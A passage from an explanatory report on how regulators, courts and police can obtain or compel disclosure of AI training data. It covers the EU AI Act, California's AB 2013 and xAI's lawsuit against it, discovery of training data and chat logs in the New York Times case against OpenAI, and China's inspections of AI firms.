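| Article 77 | The same bodies | A test of the system, organised by the market surveillance authority | The documentation is "insufficient to ascertain" whether someone has broken the law |
| Annex VII | Notified bodies, which independently assess some systems before sale | The trained model, including relevant parameters | Other reasonable means "have been exhausted and have proven to be insufficient" |

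Only some kinds of deeper access therefore depend on the records having proved insufficient. A market surveillance authority can ask for the training data without showing that the documentation failed, but an equality regulator has to find the documentation inadequate before it can request a test. Under Article 74, testing also comes before access to source code.

Starting with the records protects trade secrets and saves work when the records are enough. A regulator who wants to know whether a hiring dataset includes older applicants doesn't need to run the model. But documentation can seem complete and still not show that a model has learned a shortcut, like the classifier that recognised cows by the grass. An equality regulator who saw nothing missing might never ask for a test. The regulator could also argue that documents alone can rarely establish how a system treats people, which would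 make the condition for testing easy to meet. Because the high-risk duties have not started, courts have had little opportunity to decide between these readings.

Source code doesn't include a trained model's weights. Annex VII explicitly covers the model's parameters, but for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider can assess its own system without a notified body.

General-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have separate rules. Article 53 requires their providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. In July 2025, the European Commission issued a template for providers to list their main data sources and the internet domains from which they collected the most content. A newspaper might learn from the summary that a provider had scraped its website, but not which articles the provider used.

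The summary requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Under Article 92, the Commission can also examine a model through an API (a connection that lets software query it) or other means if the information the provider supplied is insufficient. It can also examine the most capable models to investigate systemic risks. It may appoint independent experts to carry out these examinations, so outside auditors can get access to a model this way only if the Commission appoints them.

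### California's public summaries

California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a summary of their training data before releasing a system or a substantial update to people in the state. The law also covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, the summary has to cover 12 topics, which include:

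- the sources or owners of the datasets, and what the data does for the system;
- the kinds of data and the number of data points, with ranges or estimates allowed for datasets that keep changing;
- whether the datasets contain copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- whether they contain personal information or combined information about consumers;
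- whether the developer cleaned or processed them, and why;
- when the developer collected and first used the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body. It does not exempt small companies or models with openly available weights.

OpenAI's published summary groups its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI says collection began around 2018. Because the summary covers OpenAI's systems together, a reader can't tell which data went into which model. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, also describes its data in broad groups. An illustrator might learn from such a summary where and when a developer got its images, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable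 list of individual works.

xAI has asked the courts to block the law. It argues that California is compelling it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets would be an unconstitutional taking of property. It says even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual product disclosures and that xAI has not identified a particular secret it would have to publish.

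On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement of the law against xAI while the case continues. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reported that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. The ruling will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief, and until then developers still have to publish.

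California defends the law against xAI's trade secret claim partly by saying that it asks only for high-level descriptions. This lack of detail makes the summaries less useful to auditors, but a summary detailed enough for an artist to find one drawing would give xAI a stronger argument.

AB 2013 is also weak on enforcement. It has no penalties of its own, and Shen and colleagues point out that it doesn't assign enforcement to a particular agency. California would probably use its Unfair Competition Law, which caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

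A private citizen who sues in California has to show a financial loss caused by the missing disclosure itself, not just by the use of their work in training. A developer that discloses fully may give copyright owners evidence for a much larger claim. Shen and colleagues conclude that some developers may rationally choose to risk the penalty for not disclosing.

### Training data and 20 million chats in a lawsuit

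Courts can order more detailed disclosure than either law requires developers to publish. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to train AI models. During the evidence-gathering stage of the case, OpenAI let experts for the Times and other newspapers search its training data on virtual machines it had set up for them.

In November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased the experts' work from one of these machines. OpenAI recovered much of it, but the folder structure and file names were gone. The lawyers said that without these, the newspapers could not use the recovered files to show where OpenAI had used their articles. The lawyers had no reason to think the deletion was intentional, and OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested. Even auditors with a legal right to inspect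 the data may depend on the audited company to preserve their findings.

The newspapers also wanted chat logs, which could show how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles for users. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments to users. The general duty to keep new chats ended that September.

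The newspapers asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. It later proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only conversations related to the newspapers' work. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing information that identified users. A protective order restricts who can see the logs and what they can do with them.

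OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to the case and that handing over complete chats would expose users' private lives. Removing names and addresses may not protect them, because the details of a long conversation can reveal who they are. On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. He found that Judge Wang had weighed users' privacy properly and that the law did not require her to choose the least intrusive way of providing the evidence.

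OpenAI's figure implies that about 2,000 of the 20 million conversations were relevant. Its proposed search might have found most of them, but the newspapers could not have checked how many it missed. They also needed the other conversations to calculate how often OpenAI's models reproduced their text. If they found no reproduction in a random sample of 20 million, the rule of thumb $3/n$ would give an upper limit on the rate of about one in 6.7 million, provided that their search recognised every case. Judge Wang also considered conversations relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence even if they contained no newspaper text.

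### Police inspections in China

In China, police inspect AI companies. The Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau published results from its 2026 inspections on 6 December. *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with the sources, labelling or use of training data. More than 200 AI services also failed to implement the cybersecurity protections China requires.

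The bureau did not disclose how many companies it inspected, so the 60% could represent a handful of firms or hundreds. It named none of them and announced no penalties. If police chose the companies at random, the figure would support an estimate for the whole industry, but they might have chosen firms they already suspected. "Problems" could mean anything from a missing document to illegally collected data.

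国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from China's internet regulator, lists 1,245 generative AI services that had completed the main filing process by 31 October, and 955 further applications that had registered. The 200 failing services would be about 9% of the combined total, but they could be a much larger share of the services that police inspected.

The inspectors found that one leading developer, also unnamed, had left the vetting and training of its data labellers entirely to suppliers. Such a failure may not show in the finished dataset, so an inspector would need contracts, training records or interviews to discover it. The inspectors also reported models that leaked passwords or their own hidden instructions, faults that auditors usually find by testing a running service.

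The cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security described registration as an entry procedure rather than proof of security, in a statement relayed by the business newspaper 每日经济新闻 (*公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护*, 2026). A company that builds a public service on somebody else's registered model must therefore complete its own registration and security assessment. The bureau also told companies to keep records of where their data came from and how they used it. If a company can't prove that it followed a written policy, inspectors may treat the policy as evidence of poor management.

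### The dispute over public disclosure

Supporters of public disclosure expect it to help people protect their interests. Copyright owners could look for their work, privacy advocates could look for personal data, and customers could choose between products. California also says the information helps people work out where a system's biases might come from.

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects that knowing what a dataset contains does not explain why its makers included it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run programs that collect web pages for training, but outsiders don't know what determines which pages are collected first. Earlier research found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Orr also argues that developers write documentation afterwards, making a series of improvised decisions look like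 an orderly plan and hiding the points at which somebody could have objected. More detailed lists of contents would not show how developers made those decisions.

This is a good reason to ask for records of decisions as well, but a dataset's contents are easier to verify than the reasons for choosing them. An auditor can search a dataset for a leaked password but may have no way to check a developer's explanation for including a website. Thiel found abuse images in LAION-5B without needing to know why anyone had included them. Orr's objection matters more for questions of fairness, where people may want to challenge the rule that left out their language or community.

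Shen and colleagues argue that lawmakers often require disclosures that don't match their aims. Someone who wants to know whether a developer used their photograph needs a service that can answer yes or no, and the researchers found no current policy that requires one. To judge whether a dataset is representative, an auditor needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. But a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because developers can give some examples more weight during training.

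They also doubt that the information will be accurate without enforcement, and cite American food labels as a warning. In random samples taken in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later abandoned this kind of sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. A laboratory can check a food label by measuring the product's vitamins, but an outsider with only a chatbot has no comparable way to check a summary of its training data. AB 2013 doesn't provide for anyone to audit these summaries.

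Even if the summaries are accurate, publishing them might not change what developers do or what the public understands. Shen and colleagues call this the "outcome gap". Customers may not read the summaries, and those who do may find that every large developer lists much the same broad sources.
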